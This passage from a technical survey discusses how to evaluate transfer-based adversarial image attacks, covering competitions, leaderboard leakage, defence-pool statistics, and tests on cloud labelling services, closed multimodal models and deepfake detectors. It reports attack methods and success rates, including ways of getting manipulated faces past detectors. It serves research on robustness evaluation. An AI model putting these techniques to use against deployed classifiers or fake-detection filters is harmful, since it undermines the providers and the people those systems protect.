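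The other 2021 competition, described by Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, let entrants alter pictures visibly as long as people still recognised the object. Its stated goal was to test "current defense models", but the targets were three ordinary classifiers at a time, protected only by padding and blurring the picture. Its results therefore provide little evidence about adversarial training.

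The organiser should run every defence with its usual image preprocessing, whoever supplies it. Li and colleagues tested targets on adversarial images with and without the targets' normal resizing and cropping. With a simple iterative attack from ResNet-50, these steps raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attacker does not know these steps, so a test that omits them makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

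### Near-copies

Five of the fifteen second-stage models in the defence-model competition came from a single 2021 paper. They used four architectures, one of them twice, and together they held a third of the score. If all five had behaved identically, the effective number of independent models in the mean would have been

$$\frac{1}{\sum_g w_g^2} = \frac{1}{(5/15)^2 + 10 \times (1/15)^2} \approx 6.4,$$

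where $w_g$ is the weight of each group of identical models. That is fewer than the eleven distinct groups, because the copies take so much of the weight. Real near-copies differ somewhat, so the true figure lies between 6.4 and 15. Averaging the five first and counting the result once would restore the number to eleven in the case of exact copies.

An organiser can compare defences by which altered images they fail on, instead of relying on names and architectures. If two defences fail on the same images across attacks, including both adds little to the pool, even if one is a transformer and the other a convolutional network. Two models with the same name may differ more in which images they fail on than those two do.

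Limiting entries per team also helps. The competition plan in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber et al., 2018) counted only each team's newest submission when choosing the five leading models. This stops one team from filling the top five with variants of a single network, though all five teams could still build on the same baseline.

Fenaux and colleagues removed all their surrogates from the target pool because testing an attack on a surrogate amounts to a full-access attack. This rule removes exact copies but not a surrogate's close relatives, such as a larger model that the surrogate's developers trained with the same recipe.

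### What entrants learn between rounds

A leaderboard reveals information about a hidden pool each time it scores an entry. The 2018 plan for the Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed one submission per track per day, but the competition allowed five, according to the final report, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020). Over the competition's 106 days, a team could collect about 530 scores in one track, measured on 200 validation images against the five best opponents at the time.

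The organisers limited the damage by changing the opponents after two development rounds and by using secret images for the final. However, their published counts are inconsistent, because the 600 secret images they report cannot supply two development rounds of 200 different images and a final of 500 unused ones. Either some of the final images had been used before or one of the counts is wrong.

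The unrestricted ImageNet competition replaced its target models as well as its pictures. Entrants worked for the first stage against EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception v4. The organisers then substituted three larger models, one of them a vision transformer, and gave entrants only seven days. These are the success rates of the five teams that finished on top:

| Team | First stage | Second stage | Change in points | Final place |
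|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | −4.2 | 1 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | +30.0 | 2 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | −16.2 | 3 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | −15.1 | 4 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | +1.7 | 5 |

Advers led these five in the first stage, and AdvRandom led in the second. Overfitting to the first three models could explain the change, but so could the organisers' choice of harder models for the second stage. Teams could also change their methods between stages, which probably explains GoodAdv's jump. The final ranking depended on people's judgement of 5,000 new images, where image quality counted as well as success, so the last column does not show which attack transferred best.

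AdvRandom's method is still worth copying. The team split its own models into two ensembles of eight networks each. It built each adversarial image on one ensemble, raising the perturbation limit through a fixed list from 4/255 to 64/255 until the correct label's probability on the other ensemble fell below 1%. The second ensemble served as a private held-out set, so the team had less need to test on the leaderboard.

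The defence-model competition hid its second set of 15 models so that entries could not adapt to their details, but it used the same models again in the final. Only the number of images changed, from 1,000 to 10,000 per dataset, so the final tested entries on new images but not on new models. Entrants could still prepare for the hidden models. The second-placed team, UM-SIAT, chose settings where small adjustments made little difference to the results, to help its attack work on new models. Its program also ran a ten-step attack on each model to decide which of two strategies to use.

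Swapping the models hardly affected the ranking in this competition. The six teams that finished on top had the same order in the first two stages, apart from one tie, although each lost 1.3 to 1.7 points. In the final, which used ten times as many pictures, the middle four changed places, but all six scores lay between 50.89% and 51.10%. The third-placed team, S3L, explains that the scores are so close because, on these models, about half the pictures are easy to attack and about 40% are almost impossible, so teams compete over the remaining 10%. Replacing the models is a more demanding test for transfer attacks, because their pictures are already finished, while attackers with full access can adapt to a new model as the attack runs.

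### Queries

Allowing queries changes what an evaluation measures. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, an attack could submit up to 1,000 versions of each picture to the target and see the label for each. The attack that fooled the model with the smallest change, measured as Euclidean distance, won. The organisers allowed queries because they considered transfer attacks, which have to work on many models at once, much easier to defend against.

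In their 2018 plan, Brendel and colleagues cite the 2017 contest as proof that ensemble adversarial training effectively stops transfer attacks. The 2017 results are weaker support, because one attack cut the accuracy of the published network trained this way to 1.9%. The 2020 report keeps the general claim but no longer attributes it to the contest.

Queries also take a lot of computing time. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 pictures and 1,000 queries for each combination, a full tournament needs two billion classifications. At the permitted 40 milliseconds each, this takes about 925 days on one graphics card. The organisers instead eliminated half of the entries in each of several short rounds, which reduced the maximum to 82 days. The first of these rounds used only ten pictures, so a good model could be eliminated by chance.

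This design supports a claim about attackers who can test their images on the target. An organiser who wants to learn about unknown defences needs to forbid queries, including indirect ones through a leaderboard.

### What work on reused test sets carries over

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant in a machine-learning competition can climb the leaderboard without learning anything, even when the test data are hidden. In a task with yes-or-no answers, the entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above one half, and submits their majority vote. After $k$ submissions on $n$ test items, the vote's apparent advantage over chance grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, although it does no better than chance on new data. The paper's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard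 repeats the old score, so the entrant can't tell which submissions made small accidental gains.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues then looked for the problem in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows scores on one part of the test data during a competition and decides the result on another part. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, and they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

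This is reassuring about reused pictures. A typical benchmark has 1,000 to 5,000 of them, and new pictures from the same source behave much like the old ones. But a test pool may have only five or fifteen models, and next year's defences will not come from the same source as this year's. The Ladder's error bound shrinks only with about the cube root of the number of test items, so, ignoring a logarithmic factor, it is about seven times larger for 15 models than for 5,000 pictures.

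The mechanism can still be useful if the organiser bases the margin on how much results vary between defences. A margin of half a point might be sensible for pictures, but with a pool of five defences almost any accidental gain would exceed it.

The same leak occurs without a competition when an inventor tries several settings and reports the best one on the models used to choose it. Suppose $k$ settings are equally good over the whole population, but each has its own lucky and unlucky defences, with a standard deviation of τ points. The best mean over $M$ defences then exceeds the true value by about

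$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{M}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,\dots,z_k)\big],$$

where the $z$ values are independent standard normal draws. For twenty settings the expected maximum is 1.87. With τ = 3 and five defences, the inflation is 2.5 points. With 105 defences, as in 2017, it is about half a point. Testing more pictures doesn't reduce it. The value of τ is a guess, and settings that resemble one another would give a smaller effect, but 2.5 points is more than many papers claim as their improvement.

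Li and colleagues openly report such a search in their benchmark. They tried many combinations of input transformations and momentum methods on ten models, using each model in turn as the surrogate. They chose the combination that lowered the other models' average accuracy the most, to 42.42%, and used it as the base for comparing further methods. The next two combinations scored 42.45% and 42.46%, so the choice among these three is unimportant. Some of the winner's lead over less similar combinations may still come from overfitting to those ten models, which could be checked on the benchmark's other models.

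Re-running published attacks on a common pool gives some idea of how often claimed gains last. Wang and colleagues list 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM, in roughly chronological order, and ten of them have a lower average than VMI-FGSM. They blame unfair comparisons, in which papers left out strong older attacks. Some of the ten also compute far fewer gradients than VMI-FGSM, so they may perform better for the same computing time. Tuning on the reported models could also contribute, but its effect cannot be isolated from these figures.

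An attack's inventor can avoid most of the leak by keeping two sets of models. The first is for choosing settings and may be used any number of times. The second is not used until every setting is final, and the paper reports every result on it. The second set should include families of defence that the first lacks, or it will measure only how well the settings transfer to similar defences.

### What the 66.8% baseline contains

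The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has no hidden pool, so its results show how a combined score can obscure differences between models. Its baseline for attacks on several surrogates weights four convolutional networks equally and has a reported average success rate of 66.8% across thirteen models. Those thirteen include the four surrogates, which the attack fools between 99.4% and 100% of the time. The average is 52.2% on the nine models that the attacker could not inspect. It is 50.4% on the five defences alone, and the lowest rate among them is 20.6%, on DiffPure.

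The same recalculation for the other ensemble attacks changes some comparisons:

| Attack | Thirteen models, as reported | Nine models without the surrogates | Five defences | Lowest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 24.8% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 20.7% |
| Baseline | 66.8% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 20.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% | 49.2% | 17.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% | 48.7% | 17.4% |
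| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 16.9% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% | 44.1% | 18.0% |

Whether CWA or LGV ranks higher depends on which models are averaged. CWA is ahead in the reported average, but LGV is ahead once the surrogates are excluded. CWA leads again over the five defences, but only because it scores 96.0% on the purification network NRP, where LGV scores 67.2%. LGV does better on the other four defences.

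Leaving out the four surrogates also widens MBA's lead over the baseline from 7.3 points to 10.8, mainly because both attacks are close to 100% on those models.

### How uncertain the mean is

With 1,000 pictures, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The mean over the five defences has a smaller standard error from the choice of pictures, between about 0.6 points if failures on different defences are unrelated and about 1.0 if they coincide as far as possible.

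The choice of defences matters far more. The baseline's five success rates are 43.4%, 63.0%, 31.4%, 93.8% and 20.6%. Their standard deviation is 28.9 points, so if they were a random sample of all defences, their mean would have a standard error of

$$\frac{28.9}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12.9 \text{ points.}$$

The usual 95% interval for such a small sample is wide, from about 15% to 86%. On the same assumption, reducing the standard error to 3 percentage points would take about 93 defences.

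These figures are only an illustration, because the five defences were not drawn at random and the calculation assumes a definite population to sample from. Three of the five also clean the image before classifying it, so they are not independent examples. Most importantly, a standard error measures only the variation from random sampling and makes no allowance for kinds of defence that had no chance of entering the pool. The real uncertainty about unknown defences may well be larger than 13 points, and these five numbers cannot show how much larger.

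Comparing two attacks is easier because both face the same defences. A defence that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels in the differences:

| Defence | Baseline | MBA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.4% | 48.6% | +5.2 |
| HGD | 63.0% | 90.8% | +27.8 |
| Randomised smoothing | 31.4% | 36.7% | +5.3 |
| NRP | 93.8% | 82.3% | −11.5 |
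| DiffPure | 20.6% | 24.8% | +4.2 |
| Mean | 50.4% | 56.6% | +6.2 |
| Standard error over defences | 12.9 | 12.8 | 6.3 |

Pairing the scores by defence reduces the standard error of the difference from 18.2 points to 6.3. MBA's lead of 6.2 points is about one standard error, and it shrinks to 0.8 without HGD. MBA wins on four of the five defences, but if the two attacks were equally good, it would win on at least four about 19% of the time. MBA is probably better against defences like these, with a small gain on most of them and a large one on HGD. If defences in general varied as much as these five, about 22 would be enough for a standard error of 3 points on the difference, compared with 93 for one attack's mean score.

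AdaEA's advantage is much smaller, averaging 1.0 points over the baseline. Its gains total 5.1 points, of which 3.3 come from HGD. The average gain is less than the 2.5 points that choosing among twenty settings could produce by chance in the earlier example.

### Weighting by family

A plain mean gives each defence the same weight, so the family with the most members counts most. An alternative is to average within each family first:

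$$\hat\theta_w(a) = \sum_{g} w_g \, \frac{1}{M_g} \sum_{m \in g} s(a, f_m), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1 .$$

Here $g$ runs over the families, $M_g$ is the number of defences in a family and $w_g$ is its weight. With three families of equal weight (adversarial training, smoothing and input cleaning), the baseline's score falls from 50.4% to 44.6%. MBA's score falls from 56.6% to 50.4%, so its lead changes little, from 6.2 points to 5.8.

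Weighting by family stops a group of similar entries from dominating the score, but the evaluator has to decide which defences belong together. HGD and DiffPure both clean the image, yet the baseline fools one three times as often as the other. Treating DiffPure as its own family lowers the baseline's score again, to about 43%. The evaluator also has to choose the weights. Equal weights make sense when nothing is known about how common each family is, but a company that knows which defences its products use should weight the families to match.

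An organiser can often rank two attacks without choosing weights, because an attack with the higher mean in every family wins under any weighting. MBA has a higher mean than the baseline in all three families above. This no longer holds if NRP counts as a separate family, because NRP is the one defence on which MBA loses. Even then, with the other four defences weighted equally, NRP-like defences would have to make up 48% of the population before the baseline came out ahead. RAP and VMI-FGSM changed places once defences like HGD made up about 5.5%. If organisers publish the share at which the order changes, readers can apply their own view of the population.

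Defence families are also the right unit for measuring uncertainty. Adding ten more adversarially trained models to a pool would make the estimate for that family more precise, but smoothing would still have only one model, and uncertainty about families missing from the pool would not change.

### Worst-case scores

An attack's lowest success rate is attractive for a security claim because it needs no weights. An attacker who doesn't know the defence may care more about a reliable result than a good average. The competitions show several ways to build such a score, each with its own drawbacks.

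For each image, the Adversarial Vision Challenge found the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks fooled the model, and it scored the model by the median size of these changes. Taking the smallest change for each image is stricter than using the single attack that does best overall, because different attacks may succeed on different images. The organisers chose the median to limit the effect of outliers, but a model could be easy to fool on 40% of the images and still have a good score.

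For attacks, the organisers pooled the distances over five models and all pictures and again took the median. An attack that failed completely on two of the five models would still get a finite score, though the failures would raise it. Ranking by this median favours a different kind of attack from ranking by the worst model, just as the order of the 2017 entries changed with the scoring rule.

A worst-case score also lets one defence determine an attack's result, even if that defence was built with inside knowledge of the attack. Sharma's team found that its trained network made most classifiers predict "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the picture showed. In its own defence-track entry, the team therefore returned the classifier's second choice whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy against the team's own attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%, while accuracy against MI-FGSM stayed at 44.2%.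 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this was possible only because the defence had perfect knowledge of the attack. If the lowest score decided the ranking, a rival with the same knowledge could lower an attack's rank with one such defence.

Which defence is hardest for an attack can depend on how successes are counted. The baseline's reported success rate is lowest against DiffPure, but the reported rates include the models' ordinary errors. Subtracting the largest ordinary error rate that the benchmark's tables allow for each model leaves about 12 points for DiffPure and about 5 each for adversarial training and randomised smoothing. The true ordinary error rates may be lower, which could change the order again, so the benchmark cannot show which defence is hardest for the baseline.

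Adding defences to a pool can lower the lowest score but never raise it, so organisers who report a worst case should name the defence that produced it and state the size of the pool. Attacks from different papers can be compared on this score only if it covers the same named defences in each. The lowest family mean is steadier, because one unusual defence cannot determine it unless it is the only member of its family. For the baseline, the lowest family mean is 31.4%, from randomised smoothing, a family with only one member.

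## Checking the results on deployed systems and other tasks

Every defence in the pools described so far is a model that researchers can download or rebuild. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked unknown targets, the image-labelling services that Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba sell. A customer sends a picture and receives a list of labels with confidence scores, but the provider keeps the model, its training data and any processing of the picture private.

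Mao's group altered each of 200 pictures from ten ImageNet categories in 180 settings and sent the resulting 36,000 adversarial images to the services. The settings combined nine attacks with ResNets of three depths, an Inception v3 and a VGG-16, which the group trained on about 500 pictures per category. The group started some of these surrogates from public ImageNet weights and also trained some on augmented or adversarial pictures. The perturbation limit was a tenth of the colour range, about 25/255, which can leave visible noise. The group also attacked gender recognition from face photographs on three of the services.

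### Counting successes when the labels differ

A service may label a picture of a baseball "sports" and give "baseball" a lower score, so comparing its top label with the ImageNet label would count reasonable answers as errors. Mao and colleagues read each service's answers to the unaltered pictures and chose, for each category $c$, a set $M_c$ of labels to accept. They ignored labels with a confidence below σ, which they set at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. If $P$ is the list of labels $l$ and scores $s$ that the service returns, the answer matches category $c$ when

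$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\quad l\in M_c \ \text{ and } \ s>\sigma .$$

An image counts as misclassified if the answer does not match its correct category. The measured misclassification rate is too high if $M_c$ omits acceptable labels and too low if it includes wrong ones.

The table gives misclassification rates. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. The DeepFool and FGSM columns are estimates from the group's regression for ResNets trained from scratch, which assumes that an attack adds the same number of points to the rate on every service.

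| Service | Mean over ResNet settings | DeepFool | FGSM | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 18.5% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 2.4% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% |

DeepFool barely changes the pictures, yet Google's service misclassifies more than a sixth of them. Some of these errors would probably occur on the unaltered pictures too. Mao and colleagues say that the four services have similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, so such errors may not explain why Google and Baidu look weaker. They warn against using the figures to compare providers. Differences between attacks on one service are safer evidence than the rates themselves.

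The noise changed every colour value by the full limit, up or down at random. Mao and colleagues drew up to 1,000 patterns per picture and kept the first that fooled the surrogate, without computing any gradient. These images did better on all four services than the estimates for FGSM from ResNets. The group concludes that the Euclidean size of the change matters more than the largest change to any one value. The correlation with misclassification was above 0.8 for Euclidean size and at most 0.41 for the largest change. A simpler reading is that noise this strong damages the picture for any classifier. A test on a deployed service therefore needs random noise of the same size as a control. Without it, the evaluator will credit the surrogates with errors that any strong noise would cause.

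### Which laboratory findings held

| Earlier laboratory finding | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Held: FGSM scored 7 points above its iterative form |
| Targeted images almost never transfer | Held in part: services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 3% to 10% of images |
| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed: VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs by about 8 points, and depth made no difference among ResNets |
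| Images made on VGG networks transfer best | Failed: no architecture was best throughout |
| A larger gap between the top two logits helps | Failed: the gap between the top two probabilities was a better guide |

The result for one-step attacks agrees with what Dong's group had measured on ImageNet models. It is not evidence about current methods, because the study included no attack with momentum or input transformations.

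Pretraining the surrogate on ImageNet lowered misclassification by 1.8 points but raised the rate at which the services returned the surrogate's wrong label by 2.0 points. A single measure of how closely a surrogate resembles the target cannot explain both changes. The choice of service explained 64% of the variation between the ResNet settings. Adding the attack algorithm and the surrogate's training raised this to 90%, and almost all of the increase came from the algorithm. This calculation covered only ResNet surrogates, so it does not conflict with the large differences between surrogate families on ImageNet.

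### Tests since 2025

Many recent papers end with a test on a commercial service, usually with few pictures. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) uses 50 pictures that the services first labelled correctly. On Alibaba's service, its new attack scores 80% and an older one 78%, a difference of one picture. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a lead of at least five percentage points on Baidu's service, where five points is three pictures out of 60. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) illustrates its success on Google's service with a few examples. Yang and colleagues asked two vision-language models for a one-word label and counted any change as a success, which would include a switch from "dog" to "puppy".

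A larger test gives better evidence on whether attacks keep their ranking on deployed systems. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares nine attacks on public classifiers and on five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM is the weakest attack on the eight held-out public models (28.6% on average) and the paper's own attack, GGS, is the strongest (79.9%). On the closed models, which were tested with images made on three surrogates together, the nine attacks rank in the same order except that RAP moves ahead of VMI-FGSM. The order of these two attacks also depended on HGD in Wang's benchmark.

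The size of the effect did not carry over as well. The closed models correctly named 79.2% of the unaltered pictures, 74.7% after MI-FGSM and 47.5% after GGS. GGS removed about two fifths of the correct answers, half the share expected from its public score. The exact order of the attacks was also unreliable on single models. Anthropic's model did slightly worse against MI-FGSM than against VMI-FGSM, although VMI-FGSM was clearly stronger on average.

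The newest attacks on closed models have mostly stopped using ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five image encoders instead. Three were versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and many vision-language models process images with such an encoder. The attack, IAU-FOA, alters a photograph until the encoders represent it much like a chosen second photograph. The photographs to be altered were the 1,000 development images from the 2017 competition, and the limit on the changes was 16/255. The target model described the altered photograph and the chosen one, and GPT-4o scored how similar the descriptions were. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

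| Attack | Six open models | Six commercial models | Five newer commercial models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | not tested |
| AnyAttack | 1.2% | 0.6% | not tested |

All eight attacks in the comparison, including three that the table omits, rank in the same order on the open and commercial models. However, MPCAttack's average lead over M-Attack-v2 on the commercial models comes almost entirely from the two Gemini models, where it leads by about 15 and 17 points. The two attacks are within a point of each other on the four GPT and Claude models.

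Jia and colleagues chose three of their settings by measuring success on the same six commercial models, which gave their attack information that a strict transfer attacker lacks. The five newer models are a cleaner test, and on them the attack's lead over MPCAttack grew from 16.1 to 21.5 points, so tuning to the first six models does not explain the gain.

A researcher with only ImageNet classifiers would have underestimated the threat of targeted attacks. In the 2025 comparison, MI-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 hit a chosen label on the held-out public classifiers at most 0.2% of the time. GGS reached 28.6% on the classifier most closely related to ResNet-50 but less than 9% on the others. IAU-FOA succeeded on 75% of pictures against commercial models. Matching the subject of a caption is easier than hitting one label out of 1,000, and IAU-FOA takes 300 steps instead of ten. But AnyAttack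 failed with the same encoders, limit and number of steps, so the caption measure is not trivially easy.

Some papers leave out results for settings where their attacks work less well. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports results on commercial models only with several surrogates and random input changes, because direct transfer with its default settings was less successful there. That choice is reasonable for measuring the threat, but readers cannot tell how much less successful the default attack is on commercial models than on open ones.

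### Sixty deepfake detectors

Tests on commercial models show that attack success varies between targets, but they cannot separate the causes because nobody outside the company knows how the targets differ. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) controlled these differences by training their own targets. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. There was one detector for every combination of six backbones (the underlying network architecture), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets contained one kind of manipulation each, and the fifth contained all four.

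They used each of the 60 detectors as a surrogate to make adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated pictures, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested these on the other 59. That gives 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. An attack succeeded if the target classified the original as manipulated but the adversarial version as authentic. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, optimises each image over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, so that it depends less on exact pixel positions. Both fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time.

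The table gives the increase in success when surrogate and target share a property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Pretraining | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
| Training data | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

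An evaluator using AutoAttack would conclude that architecture determines transfer, while with CW-EOT, pretraining and data would seem more important. The usual pool of ImageNet models covers only the easier case for training data, where surrogates and targets are trained on the same images.

With every other detector used in turn as the surrogate, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%. Only 9 of the 59 possible surrogates for any target share its backbone, so these averages mostly reflect the 50 that don't. They don't apply to an attacker who guesses that the target uses a popular public backbone.

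A low average can also conceal that different surrogates fool the target on different pictures. Let $A_k$ be the event that the image made on surrogate $k$ succeeds, for a picture drawn at random. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[A_k]\;\le\;\max_k \Pr[A_k]\;\le\;\Pr\big[A_1\cup\dots\cup A_K\big].$$

The left side is the surrogates' average success rate, the middle is the best single surrogate's rate, and the right side is the share of pictures on which at least one surrogate fools the target. If ten surrogates each fool the target on a different tenth of the pictures, the average is 10% and the right side is 100%. Mamede and colleagues call the right side an oracle score and compute it in two ways. The strict version excludes surrogates that share the target's backbone or whose training data include all of the target's manipulated pictures.

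| Score, averaged over the 60 targets | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all other detectors | 7.2% | 19.5% | |
| Strict oracle | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Oracle over all other detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

The strict oracle still tries 60 or 80 versions of each picture, because it combines two attacks with 30 eligible surrogates for most targets and 40 for targets trained on all four manipulations. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback cannot know which version will work, and Mamede and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on such an attack. The score is more realistic for somebody who needs only one copy of a fake to get past a filter and can upload all of them.

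The 64.5% figure may be too high for other systems, for two reasons. First, the strict rule allows surrogate and target to share their pretraining, which had the largest effect under CW-EOT. Second, the detectors were often uncertain, and repeated attempts will flip pictures near the decision threshold more easily. On a mixture of all the manipulations, their mean AUC (the chance that a detector gives a random manipulated picture a higher score than a random authentic one) was 75.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Testing sixty random noise patterns on each picture would be a useful control. Each detector was also trained only once, so the study does not measure how much chance variation in training affects transfer.

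### What a public pool could reproduce

An ImageNet pool could reproduce most of the difficulties in these studies without access to a commercial service. An evaluator can vary backbone, pretraining and training data, as Mamede and colleagues did, and publish the results for every pair with the oracle score beside the mean. Adding models trained on other image datasets would introduce some of the mismatch with a company's private data.

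Three obstacles are harder to reproduce:

- **Unknown preprocessing.** Jia's group passed images through six filters before sending them to six commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures per model. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's success from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a 3 by 3 median filter lowered it to 60.5%. The three attacks they compared kept their order under every filter. A public pool can include the same filters, but it cannot show which ones a provider uses.
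- **Different labels.** Public ImageNet models share one list of 1,000 categories. A commercial service needs a mapping, a confidence threshold or a second model as judge, and each of these can change the measured rate.
- **Changing models.** MPCAttack succeeded 45.3% of the time on GPT-5.5 and between 25.0% and 31.5% on the three GPT-5.6 models. IAU-FOA did worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (75.6% against 82.2%) but slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on 3.5 Flash (81.2% against 77.6%). A published rate for a closed model can be out of date after one release, while a downloaded model stays the same.

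*JECA^2* (2026), which asks closed models whether pictures are real or fake, calls its results snapshots for that reason. It counts successes only on pictures that the model first identified as fake, and recommends logging the exact model identifier, the date, the prompt, the rule for reading answers and every raw response. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) adds the sampled pairs of pictures, the random seeds and the inference settings to that list, and warns that a fixed prompt and model name do not guarantee the same answers later. An evaluator can reduce the effect of such changes by running all the attacks in a comparison on the same day, together with the unaltered pictures. Resending a fixed batch some weeks later would show how much the service has changed.
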